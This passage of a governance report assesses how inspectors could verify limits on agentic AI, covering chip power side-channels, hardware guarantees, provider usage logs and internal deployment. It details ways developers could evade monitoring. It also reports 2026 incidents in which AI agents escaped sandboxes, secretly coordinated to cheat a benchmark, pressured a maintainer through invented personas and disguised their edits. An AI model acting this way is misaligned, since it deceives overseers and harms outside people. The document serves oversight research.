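All these results depend on genuine readings. A developer that controls its own machines could forge the telemetry, or replay readings from a permitted job while the chip does something else. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on the machine's own telemetry by measuring electric current from outside. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models, each in training and inference,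 and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Accuracy was still 95 per cent at about 38,000 readings a second, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

The outside probe also worked against most disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four, and their classifier caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time without having been trained on them. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during the optimizer update raised this to at least 98 per cent but caused some false alarms.

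Disguising training also slows it down, by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At the upper end, a developer would need more than three times as many chip-hours for the same training. However, somebody has to install the probes and make sure that nobody moves them, which probably requires a permanent presence at the data centre. The result also comes from a single chip, so it doesn't show that the method works on other types.

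### Why most alarms could be false

An accuracy of 98 per cent sounds high enough to act on, but the share of alarms that are real also depends on how common training is. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9 per cent of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others (its false-positive rate). Suppose an inspector collects 10,000 windows from a data centre, and 1 per cent of them are training:

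- real alarms: 100 × 0.989 ≈ 99
- false alarms: 9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303
- share of alarms that are real: 99 / (99 + 303) ≈ 25 per cent

Only about one alarm in four is real. In the study, 97.4 per cent of alarms were real because more than half of the windows came from training.

| Share of windows that are training | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 25% |
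| 0.1% | 3% |

Inspectors could not follow up every alarm at a large cluster. A cluster of 10,000 chips running only inference would produce about 880,000 false alarms a day from 28.8 million windows.

Inspectors could instead combine the windows from each job. Almost every window of a training run should set off an alarm, compared with about three in a hundred for an ordinary inference job. A hundred windows would leave little doubt if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an unusual but lawful job may resemble training for as long as it runs. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that real data centres do a wider range of work than they tested, including serving many users at once. Inspectors would have to investigate unusual jobs one by one or retrain the classifier on them.

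Monitoring hardware signals works best where the operator has declared that no training takes place, because a training run lasting days should stand out. However, a tool-only rule permits a great deal of training. In a data centre where a developer is lawfully training a medical model, an alarm that correctly detects training gives the inspector no new information.

### Rollouts are inference

Neither classifier was built to distinguish training a tool from training an agent, and both kinds of training involve the same steps. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs included image classifiers and language models, but none of the runs they list used reinforcement learning.

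Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty because most of its run time goes to rollouts, during which the weights do not change. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this for an 8-billion-parameter model learning to repair software. The rollouts had 32 chips and the weight updates had 8, but the rollouts still took 81.8 per cent of the run time. They ran for about four and a half times as long as the updates, on four times as many chips, so the updates used only about 5 per cent of the busy chip time. A perfect classifier would label the other 95 per cent as inference.

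The updates still look like training, and an inspector watching the right eight chips should find them. But reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which a tool-only rule might allow, produces the same kind of update.

Rollouts can also move between chips. According to Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek and the teams behind the Kimi and Seed models run rollouts on idle chips or on chips that other work can reclaim at any time. PEARL runs rollouts on the training chips while those chips wait for the next batch, so the same chip may switch between training and inference many times a day.

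Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) went further in *ROSE* by running rollouts on chips that were also serving customers. Companies provide enough of these chips for peak demand, so many are underused. When the team replayed a day of real traffic on eight chips, the traffic used an average of only 18.9 per cent of their processing capacity. ROSE keeps the customers' model and the model in training on the same chip and gives the customers priority. It completed training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as systems with a fixed set of chips.

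If a chip runs two inference jobs at once, one answering customers and the other running practice tasks for a model being trained as an agent, a probe on its power cable would record their combined current. A developer may share chips this way just to save money, with no intent to hide anything. A rule that allowed inference on any chip and checked only for training would leave most of the agent's practice unexamined.

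### Signals that might separate agentic training

The sandboxes in which an agent trains often run on other machines, so every tool call crosses the network. Equipment that recorded the connections could show a group of AI chips exchanging short messages with thousands of sandboxes. But lawful coding and mathematics tools also use sandboxes, so this traffic alone would be weak evidence of forbidden training.

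An agent's pattern of work may also be visible in the power draw, because each tool result triggers another prefill, which interrupts decoding. In one interval that Zhu and colleagues recorded, prefill handled 97 per cent of the tokens in 26 per cent of the time. A chatbot that writes long answers to short questions would divide its time between prefill and decoding differently. This signal might therefore distinguish an agent from a chatbot, but an agent working for a customer would produce much the same pattern as one in training. Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings can't settle the question, because their inference consisted only of prefill.

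Regular transfers of new weights to the chips that run the rollouts are a more specific sign of reinforcement learning. In Zhu and colleagues' example, these transfers would happen roughly every 12 minutes, while a model serving customers may keep the same weights for weeks. An inspector who saw one group of chips send new weights to another several times an hour would have good reason to suspect reinforcement learning.

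The transfers can be small, though. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the weights typically stay the same from one update to the next, so ROSE sends only the changes. This saves time when the training and serving chips are in different data centres, but it also makes the transfers harder to distinguish from other traffic. The changes still have to arrive regularly, so an inspector could look for their timing as well as their size.

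Several signals together would be stronger evidence than any one alone. Frequent weight transfers suggest reinforcement learning, and heavy sandbox traffic from the same chips suggests that the model is learning to use tools. Even together, these signals would not show how broad the tasks were, so inspectors would still need the training records.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these signals for this purpose. Researchers could run a fairly simple one by recording the power and network traffic of the same chips while they run a chatbot, a customer's coding agent, rollouts for mathematics and rollouts in simulated offices, then checking whether a classifier can tell the workloads apart. A developer hosting the test could supply most of these workloads from its ordinary business.

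### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues regard workload classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to check a rule about specific types of development. They propose starting from what the developer declares, then checking whether it did the declared work, whether that work followed the rules, whether its known data centres did anything else on a large scale, and whether it has hidden data centres.

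They describe six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle be enough to answer all four questions. A developer would then have to defeat all six to hide a violation. The right-hand column of the table applies their scheme to agentic training.

| Layer | How it works | Main obstacle | Possible use against agentic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the code and data they used | Current chips are not secure enough | Tie a training run to its tasks and rewards |
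| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Reveal sandbox traffic and weight transfers |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power and similar signals, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work | Wide margins of error | Reveal chip time that the declaration does not explain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Reveal the purpose of a project |
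| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Some people lie well | Test whether accounts of a project agree |
| National intelligence | States gather information without the developer's help | Others can't easily check the findings | Find projects that nobody declared |

Power readings are more useful when the inspector can compare them with what the developer has declared. Without a declaration, the inspector can only use them to judge whether a chip is training. If the developer has declared a particular job, the inspector can run part of it on trusted chips, record how the power changes, and check whether the developer's chips show the same pattern. This check might catch a developer who declared customer service but was really running rollouts, even though both are inference. Baker and colleagues caution that a developer might be able to imitate the expected pattern, and list this as a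 problem that still needs research.

Network taps can reveal the content of traffic only if it is unencrypted or the developer shares the key, and developers have good reasons to encrypt it, such as preventing the theft of their weights. Even if the traffic is encrypted, a tap could still record which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged, which may be enough to detect regular weight transfers.

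The number of monitoring devices needed is also a problem. Narrow margins of error could require a sensor or a tap for every AI chip, and Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Inspectors could instead put one sensor on each server rack, but they would then be more likely to miss small jobs.

Small jobs are a particular problem for a tool-only rule, because the six layers are meant to catch work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Even 1,000 chips running for two months would use 1.44 million chip-hours, 9,000 times as many as each of the smaller fine-tuning experiments by Raoof and colleagues. Baker and colleagues doubt that analog sensors or staff reports would reliably catch small-scale use of a frontier model. They think taps and on-chip features might, because these could give a full view of the code and data. A tool-only rule would therefore depend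 most on these two layers, which need the most new hardware.

### What chips would have to guarantee

Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry would need three protections before an inspector could rely on it in a developer's own data centre. The developer must not be able to alter the readings at their source. The chip must sign the readings before sending them, so that nobody can replace them or resend old ones. The inspector must also be able to confirm that the monitoring software is the approved version, since a modified version could label every workload as inference.

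Protections built into chips in this way belong to a wider group called hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four main uses: reporting what a chip has trained or run, showing which chips are connected, proving where a chip is, and stopping it from working without a valid licence. Reports could cover the data and training techniques as well as the amount of computing. A tool-only rule would need reports on data and techniques, because a chip's location or the size of its cluster does not reveal what it is training.

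The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can read all the data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip. Opening the enclosure erases the secret key that the device uses to sign its reports, so a tampered device can no longer produce valid ones. Many devices could combine their records into a single statement, such as that a model's training stayed below a certain limit, without revealing the exact figure.

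The guarantee processor could also enforce rules by halting any training run that used a forbidden technique. It could stop the chip altogether if the owner failed to install an update every three months or so. Whoever wrote the updates would have great power over the world's computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that any change could require the agreement of a group of states, and that the whole design should be open to inspection.

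To detect agentic training, the guarantee processor would need a definition of it that could be applied automatically. The processor could confirm that a run used the declared code and data, which would make training records much harder to falsify. It could perhaps also recognise a program that collects rollouts and turns them into weight updates. But the sandboxes often run on ordinary processors outside the enclosure, and people would still have to judge what the tasks were for. The guarantee processor may be most useful for ensuring that the tasks inspectors judge are the ones used in training.

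### How near such chips are

Existing chips fall well short of providing usage records that a verifier could trust. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use, and that someone who controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Nvidia offers a protected mode called Confidential Computing, but researchers have broken it at low cost with physical attacks that the company does not claim to prevent.

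Other companies' security features have a similar history. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities that Intel reported in 2024 across its own and AMD's protected computing technologies. A flaw in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Developing better chips would take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate that chips that measure their own computing would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years before enough of them are in use. A chip that also recognised agentic training would presumably take longer. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules.

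It may be enough for tampering with a chip to leave a mark, even if the chip can't prevent it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends this standard, which nuclear inspectors already use. Inspectors would then open a random sample of chips. If a developer had altered 1 per cent of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it had altered only ten, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and ten chips can do 160 chip-hours of training in 16 hours.

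Monfared and colleagues tested a method that needs no trusted chip. The inspector's computer sends the chip a new mathematical puzzle at an unpredictable moment and times the answer. A busy chip takes longer, and different puzzles test how busy different parts are, such as the memory or the circuits that multiply matrices. The delays could show that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not what it is working on. The puzzles also use power and slow down lawful jobs.

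## Can usage records reveal tools run as agents?

A company that serves a model to customers can record every call they make to it, and these records show far more about how people use the model than a chip's power draw does. They matter most under a deployment rule, which allows the same weights in a chat window but forbids them in a scaffold that runs unsupervised. But the scaffold usually runs on the customer's computer, so the company has to infer from the calls that it exists.

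### What a provider sees

Most model services treat each call separately. The customer's software sends the whole conversation every time, with the newest item at the end. A provider that reads these requests sees the instructions, the definitions of any tools the model may use, and the results of earlier tool calls. A provider that doesn't read the text still has the time of each call and the number of tokens the model read and wrote. It also knows how much of the input the model had processed before, because a prefix cache stores intermediate results for recent text to avoid repeating the work. From the account, the provider also has a name, a payment method and an internet address.

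Suppose the programmer with the faulty project spends an hour one afternoon asking a model for advice, and makes 12 calls. That night the programmer connects the same model to a scaffold and goes to bed, and the scaffold makes 900 calls in nine hours. The provider's log might include these entries:

| User | Call | Time | Tokens read | Tokens written | Newest item in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
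| Person | 1 | 14:02:10 | 350 | 420 | A question |
| Person | 2 | 14:03:55 | 830 | 510 | A follow-up question |
| Person | 3 | 14:21:30 | 2,240 | 380 | An error message that the person pasted in |
| Person | 12 | 14:58:40 | 7,900 | 450 | A last question |
| Scaffold | 1 | 22:00:04 | 20,000 | 180 | The programmer's instruction |
| Scaffold | 2 | 22:00:11 | 20,820 | 240 | A list of files |
| Scaffold | 3 | 22:00:19 | 23,960 | 210 | The contents of a file |
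| Scaffold | 100 | 22:58:47 | 193,000 | 260 | A test log |
| Scaffold | 101 | 22:59:30 | 20,000 | 190 | A summary of the work so far |
| Scaffold | 900 | 06:59:12 | 193,000 | 600 | A test log with no failures |

In the afternoon, a person supplied the newest item in every call, after gaps of two to nearly 18 minutes. At night, the person wrote only the first instruction, and almost every later call ended with the result of the model's last action. The input grew by about 1,750 tokens a call until it approached the model's limit of 200,000. The scaffold then replaced the conversation with a summary, so the input shrank at call 101. By morning the model had read about 96 million tokens, compared with about 50,000 in the afternoon.

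Real agents leave logs much like this. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the median call, the model reread about 119,000 tokens from the cache, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. At least 99 per cent of the calls triggered by a tool result had a longer input than the previous call. The gaps between calls were mostly short, but the 4 per cent of tool calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85 per cent of all the time spent on tools.

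The order of the tool calls is another clue. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) found on five benchmarks that agents mostly read and explore at first, then shift to running programs and writing. A batch job that repeats one operation would have the same mix of calls throughout.

### Why a simple cutoff fails

The largest published comparison comes from Microsoft. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026) compared a research agent, which answers a request through a long series of searches, with a company chat service. They analysed more than 121 million calls without looking at what users or models wrote.

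| Measure | Research agent | Chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions recorded | 691,293 in eight days | 13.2 million in one day |
| Median calls per session | 13 | 3 |
| Calls per session at the 99th percentile | 160 | 52 |
| Calls per user message | 9.4 | 2.5 |
| Calls that the application made by itself | 89% | 60% |
| Share of input already in the cache | 80% | 27% |

A limit on calls per session would not separate agents from chat reliably, even though the averages differ clearly. About 1 per cent of the chat sessions had 52 calls or more, so a limit of 52 would flag about 130,000 chat sessions a day. The research agent had only about 86,000 sessions a day, and the limit would miss more than half of them. The time between calls is no better as a test. The median gap was between 6 and 10 seconds for both the agent and the chat service, because the chat service also uses tools and several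 models to answer a question. Agents can also have long gaps between calls. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of traffic from three deployed agents and found that their sessions spent far more time idle than working, partly because users stopped to think or to approve an action.

Calls per user message would be a better measure because it is close to the definition of an agent. Microsoft could calculate it because it runs the application and knows which messages came from users. A provider that sells access to outside developers sees only that a message is labeled "user", and a scaffold can put that label on a tool result.

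The provider also has to know which calls belong together. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) lists two records of coding agents in real use, with 83.4 and 1.6 calls per session. The second covers only two hours of traffic, and the two may group calls differently, but an inspector who saw only the second would mistake its agents for chatbots. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate calls from outside customers into sessions. A provider could match calls whose inputs begin with the same text, as a prefix cache already does. But summaries like the one at call 101 would prevent later calls from matching earlier ones, and customers who use the same published scaffold would send the same opening instructions, so their calls could be matched by mistake.

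### Lawful jobs with the same pattern

A translation company might also make 900 calls overnight, one for each page of a manual. Nobody is awake, and the calls arrive faster than a person could type. But each call contains a different page and the input does not grow, so the provider can easily tell this job from the programmer's agent. Telling them apart gets a little harder if the software adds the previous page's translation to keep the terms consistent, because each call then contains the previous call's result.

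Automated testing is much harder to tell apart from real agent use. Before a shop launches a customer service assistant, it might have a program pose as a thousand customers who want refunds, using a copy of the shop's database. The log would show long conversations, tool calls, growing inputs and no people, just as a real agent's would, and the provider couldn't see that the orders were fake. Anthropic could not tell from its own data whether financial trades that its model ordered ever took place, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests.

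Checks of usage records would also flag lawful agents. The most autonomous activities Anthropic found included routine checks on computer systems, meeting reminders, and watching an inbox for urgent messages. A tool-only rule might permit all three as narrow agents, even though a general model does the work. To distinguish them from a general agent, an inspector would need to know the range of tasks each one performs, which an inspector cannot learn from token counts.

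### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how much autonomy customers give a model. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from outside customers' traffic. It gave its model Claude each call, along with the instructions and conversation before it, and used Claude to score the call's autonomy and risk from 1 to 10 and judge whether a person was involved.

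Claude classified 73 per cent of the calls as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8 per cent as irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The complex tasks, where people were involved less often, are the ones that would matter most under a tool-only rule.

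The true share of supervised calls may be lower than 73 per cent, because Anthropic checked Claude's judgements and found that it had sometimes identified a person where there was none. The share may also be higher, because a customer's employee may review the results in another program, which Anthropic can't observe. The sample consists of single calls, so it does not show how long any agent worked.

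Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, its own product. Half of all turns (the time from a user's message until Claude stops) lasted less than about 45 seconds. New users let Claude act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Someone may therefore be watching a session logged as automatically approved, and users may approve actions without reading them. Anthropic advises against requiring people to approve every action, because it expects this to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. A tool-only rule that defines an agent by the lack of approval would have to require approval for nearly every action.

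The method's privacy protections are its biggest weakness for an inspector. Anthropic groups similar calls into clusters, and its software drops any cluster with too few calls or customers. This stops analysts from singling out individuals, but it would also hide an unusual agent that only one customer runs. The method can measure how common supervised use is, but it was not built to find rare violations.

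### Knowing the customer

An inspector who finds a suspicious account needs to know who controls it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies that rent out chips should keep records, check customers' identities and help enforce AI rules, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These companies already collect names, payment details and hours of chip use, and measure power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues think this information is enough to estimate how much computing a customer used and to tell large training runs from inference. But the companies usually can't, by design, inspect a customer's code or data, so they could not tell a chatbot from an agent. The proposal does not cover services that sell access to a ready-made model, although Heim and colleagues say its methods could help there too.

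American policy has since focused on who rents chips and where they are based. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The Cloud Security Act, a bill two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

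A stricter federal rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but does not require them to check what those customers run. A single agent also needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

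Some model customers go to great lengths to evade identity checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on the answers. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, fewer than the programmer's scaffold made in one night. The Hacker News (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed these exchanges with other traffic, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Someone hiding an agent could also spread its calls across accounts, because each call carries the whole conversation.

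Providers can respond. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that since July 2026 Anthropic has been able to ask a small group of users with flagged accounts for a selfie and a passport or driving licence. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data that distillation campaigns collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anthropic had a commercial reason to stop these campaigns, but it would have less reason to look for paying customers who run agents unless the law held it responsible for them.

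### Labels for agents

A regulator could require every agent to carry an identifier, a label showing providers and websites which system is acting and who runs it. Some platforms already do this. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, runs coding agents under their own account names, so outsiders can count them. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected public records of 554,496 runs, 98.8 per cent of them by GitHub's own Copilot agent, with an average of 45.6 tool calls per session. However, about a quarter of the sessions do not record which model ran.

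Like any other declaration, an identifier helps inspectors check agents that people admit to running, but someone with a forbidden agent would leave it off. Identifiers can also be false. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that ordinary scripts can pose as agents by using software made for agents.

Websites can try to recognise unlabelled agents. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) compared more than 14,000 human sessions with 1,025 in which Claude controlled a browser. Its detector caught every agent session, even when the agent replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements. It recognised the agents by how browser automation software issues clicks, not by how Claude made its decisions. An agent that used different software might therefore go undetected, and the detector can't show whether a person approved each click.

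### What auditors could read

An auditor can use call counts to look for forbidden agents without reading everyone's conversations. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a month and 1,000 of them run forbidden agents. If the auditor reads 300 sessions at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the auditor first uses call counts to pick out the 10,000 longest sessions, and all 1,000 violations are among them, reading 30 of those at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding one. An operator who knew this would split the work into short sessions, so the auditor should also read some of the shorter ones.

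Zhu and colleagues published data that could serve as a model for the first stage. They replaced names with stable pseudonyms and removed the text of messages and tool results, but kept the times, token counts and lengths. A provider could give auditors such records for all its customers and release the text only for the sessions the auditors select.

Some business customers have contracts that forbid the provider to keep their prompts, but the provider could still keep times and token counts. Arya and colleagues compared the research agent with the chat service without reading any text, but they also knew which calls belonged to the same session and which ones a user had started. A provider that serves outside developers often doesn't know this. The provider could also run a classifier on each call as it arrives and store only the result, but an auditor would then have no text to check the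 result against. Heim and colleagues note that some governments already require communications companies to keep records of customers' activities for a fixed period. A similar law could cover the times and sizes of model calls but not their content.

The auditor also has to trust that the log is complete. A developer that serves its own model could delete the records of a favoured customer. Invoices and bank payments offer a partial check, because the tokens in the log should match the tokens that customers paid for. This check would miss calls that nobody is billed for, including those made by the developer's own staff.

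### Agents that no single provider can see

Customers can also divide an agent's work among several providers, so that each has only part of the log. This need not cost much if they rotate among two or three services, because each would still have most of the conversation in its cache. Sending every call to a service that had never seen the conversation would cost far more. In Zhu and colleagues' data, rereading cached text made up 59.5 per cent of the bill, although providers charge only about a tenth of the normal price for it, so the bill would rise about sixfold without caching.

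Some customers reach many models through one intermediary, which can see more than any single provider. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to models from many developers. An inspector could ask such a company for the same kind of records, but customers who wanted to hide an agent could go to the providers directly.

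If users run a model themselves, no provider log exists. Zhu and colleagues mention two open-source coding agents, OpenCode and DeepCode, that work with local models. Someone who rents the chips still leaves a name and a record of hours with the cloud company, but someone who owns them does not. Eight H100s can run many capable models with public weights, and MIRI's draft agreement would require people to declare a cluster only if it had at least 16.

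Some evidence may remain on the programmer's machine. By default, Claude Code and Codex save a log of each session, including the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The log also records the permission mode, which shows whether the agent had to ask before acting. An inspector who obtained the log could reconstruct what the agent did that night, but the programmer could easily delete it or write a scaffold that keeps no log.

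Network traffic can also reveal agents. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) shows that encrypted traffic between a user and an agent still has recognisable patterns in the size and timing of its packets. Finding agents this way is easier than judging what they do. *ANT* (2026) tested 13 methods of spotting risky agent behavior in such traffic. All were more than 90 per cent accurate, but seven caught fewer than half of the malicious cases, which is possible when most of the traffic is harmless. An employer could use these methods on its own network, but a regulator would have to monitor the connections of people not suspected of anything. If the model, the scaffold and the files are all on one computer, there may be no traffic to monitor.

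## Can outsiders check that a developer does not use agents internally?

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, whether or not it has released them. A developer can run its own model on its own chips without opening an account or receiving a bill. The model, the scaffold and the logs all belong to the developer, so an inspector who wants to know what its agents did has to ask the developer.

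Internal models may also be more capable than any model outsiders can test. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected AI companies to deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Their employer, the safety group Apollo Research, thinks companies may never release some of them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* says internal deployment is attractive because a company that automates AI research gets more of its scarcest resource, research talent, and can do so out of sight of regulators and competitors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI has at least one internal-only model, which it agreed in November 2026 to show to a non-profit research lab.

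Suppose a developer sells a chat assistant that passes every test of passivity, but uses a stronger, unreleased model as an agent to run its own experiments. Neither tests before release nor checks on customers would detect the internal agent. Because its work helps to build the next model, this may be the use of agents that a tool-only rule most needs to prevent.

### How much work AI already does

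Developers already use agents internally and would have to give up an established practice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His statement does not separate agents from tools, because it presumably includes code that a programmer asked for and accepted in an editor.

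In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in its public risk report in August, described its research as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

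At that rate, research that takes a year with AI would take nearly two years without it. A tool-only rule would slow a developer less, since its staff could still ask a model questions and accept its edits. The public figures do not show how much of the gain comes from agents rather than tools. But if even half comes from agents, a developer that cheated would soon be well ahead of one that complied.

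The same speed-up might help inspectors tell when a company stops using agents. If agents do much of the work, stopping them should reduce the number of experiments the company completes and the amount of code it adds each week. Inspectors with records from the months before the ban could look for this drop. If they didn't find one, they would have reason to look more closely, though better tools or more staff could also explain why output hadn't fallen.

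Outsiders should not rely on a developer's staff to estimate the starting point. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey about model use as evidence, but METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

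### Agents outside their sandboxes

In 2026 the public learned of three major incidents in which agents escaped their sandboxes and acted without authorisation. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) collects the main findings.

The best known case is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. METR investigated it without payment from OpenAI, concentrating on the week from 7 to 13 July. It found that 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack, aiming to cheat on a benchmark of security tasks. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in less than a week. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped. METR published its findings on 26 August, about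 six weeks after the events.

During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI noticed because the agent had bypassed some network restrictions, which set off a security alert.

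In the third case, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. On 26 May they began making some of their edits under an administrator's name. The case became public in early September, more than three months later, although OpenAI seems to have known about it for much of that time. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

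No developer was trying to hide agents in these cases, so they can't show how well a determined cheat would do, but they do show that an honest declaration can be false. An inspector who read OpenAI's plans for the July tests would have found many separate tasks and no mention of 700 agents working as a team. An inspector who read the agents' logs one at a time could also have missed the scale of the joint project. A rule requiring developers to declare their agents would therefore also have to require them to monitor for undeclared teamwork.

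### What the law requires

California's SB 53 is the clearest American law on internal use. As enacted in 2025, it requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also requires them to report critical safety incidents and protects employees who report dangers.

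SB 53 does not require a developer to show that it has no agents. A company could run thousands of them and still comply, as long as it described the risks and reported the incidents. Amodei argues that governments now need to go beyond such transparency laws. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require independent tests of powerful models in four areas, including automated AI research. These tests would show whether a model could automate AI research, but not whether its developer was using it to do so.

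The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. The duties behind the code apply to models placed on the EU market, so a model used only inside the company may not be covered.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training of models and the finished products. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and promised to do the same. Anthropic's commitment was the first step in a longer plan that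 also included agreements between governments.

The commitment addresses whether a developer's disclosures are complete, which published reports cannot establish. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that timing matters too, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

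Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. It also admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic then reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Сизов (2026) summarises the terms in that post for Ukrainian readers in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

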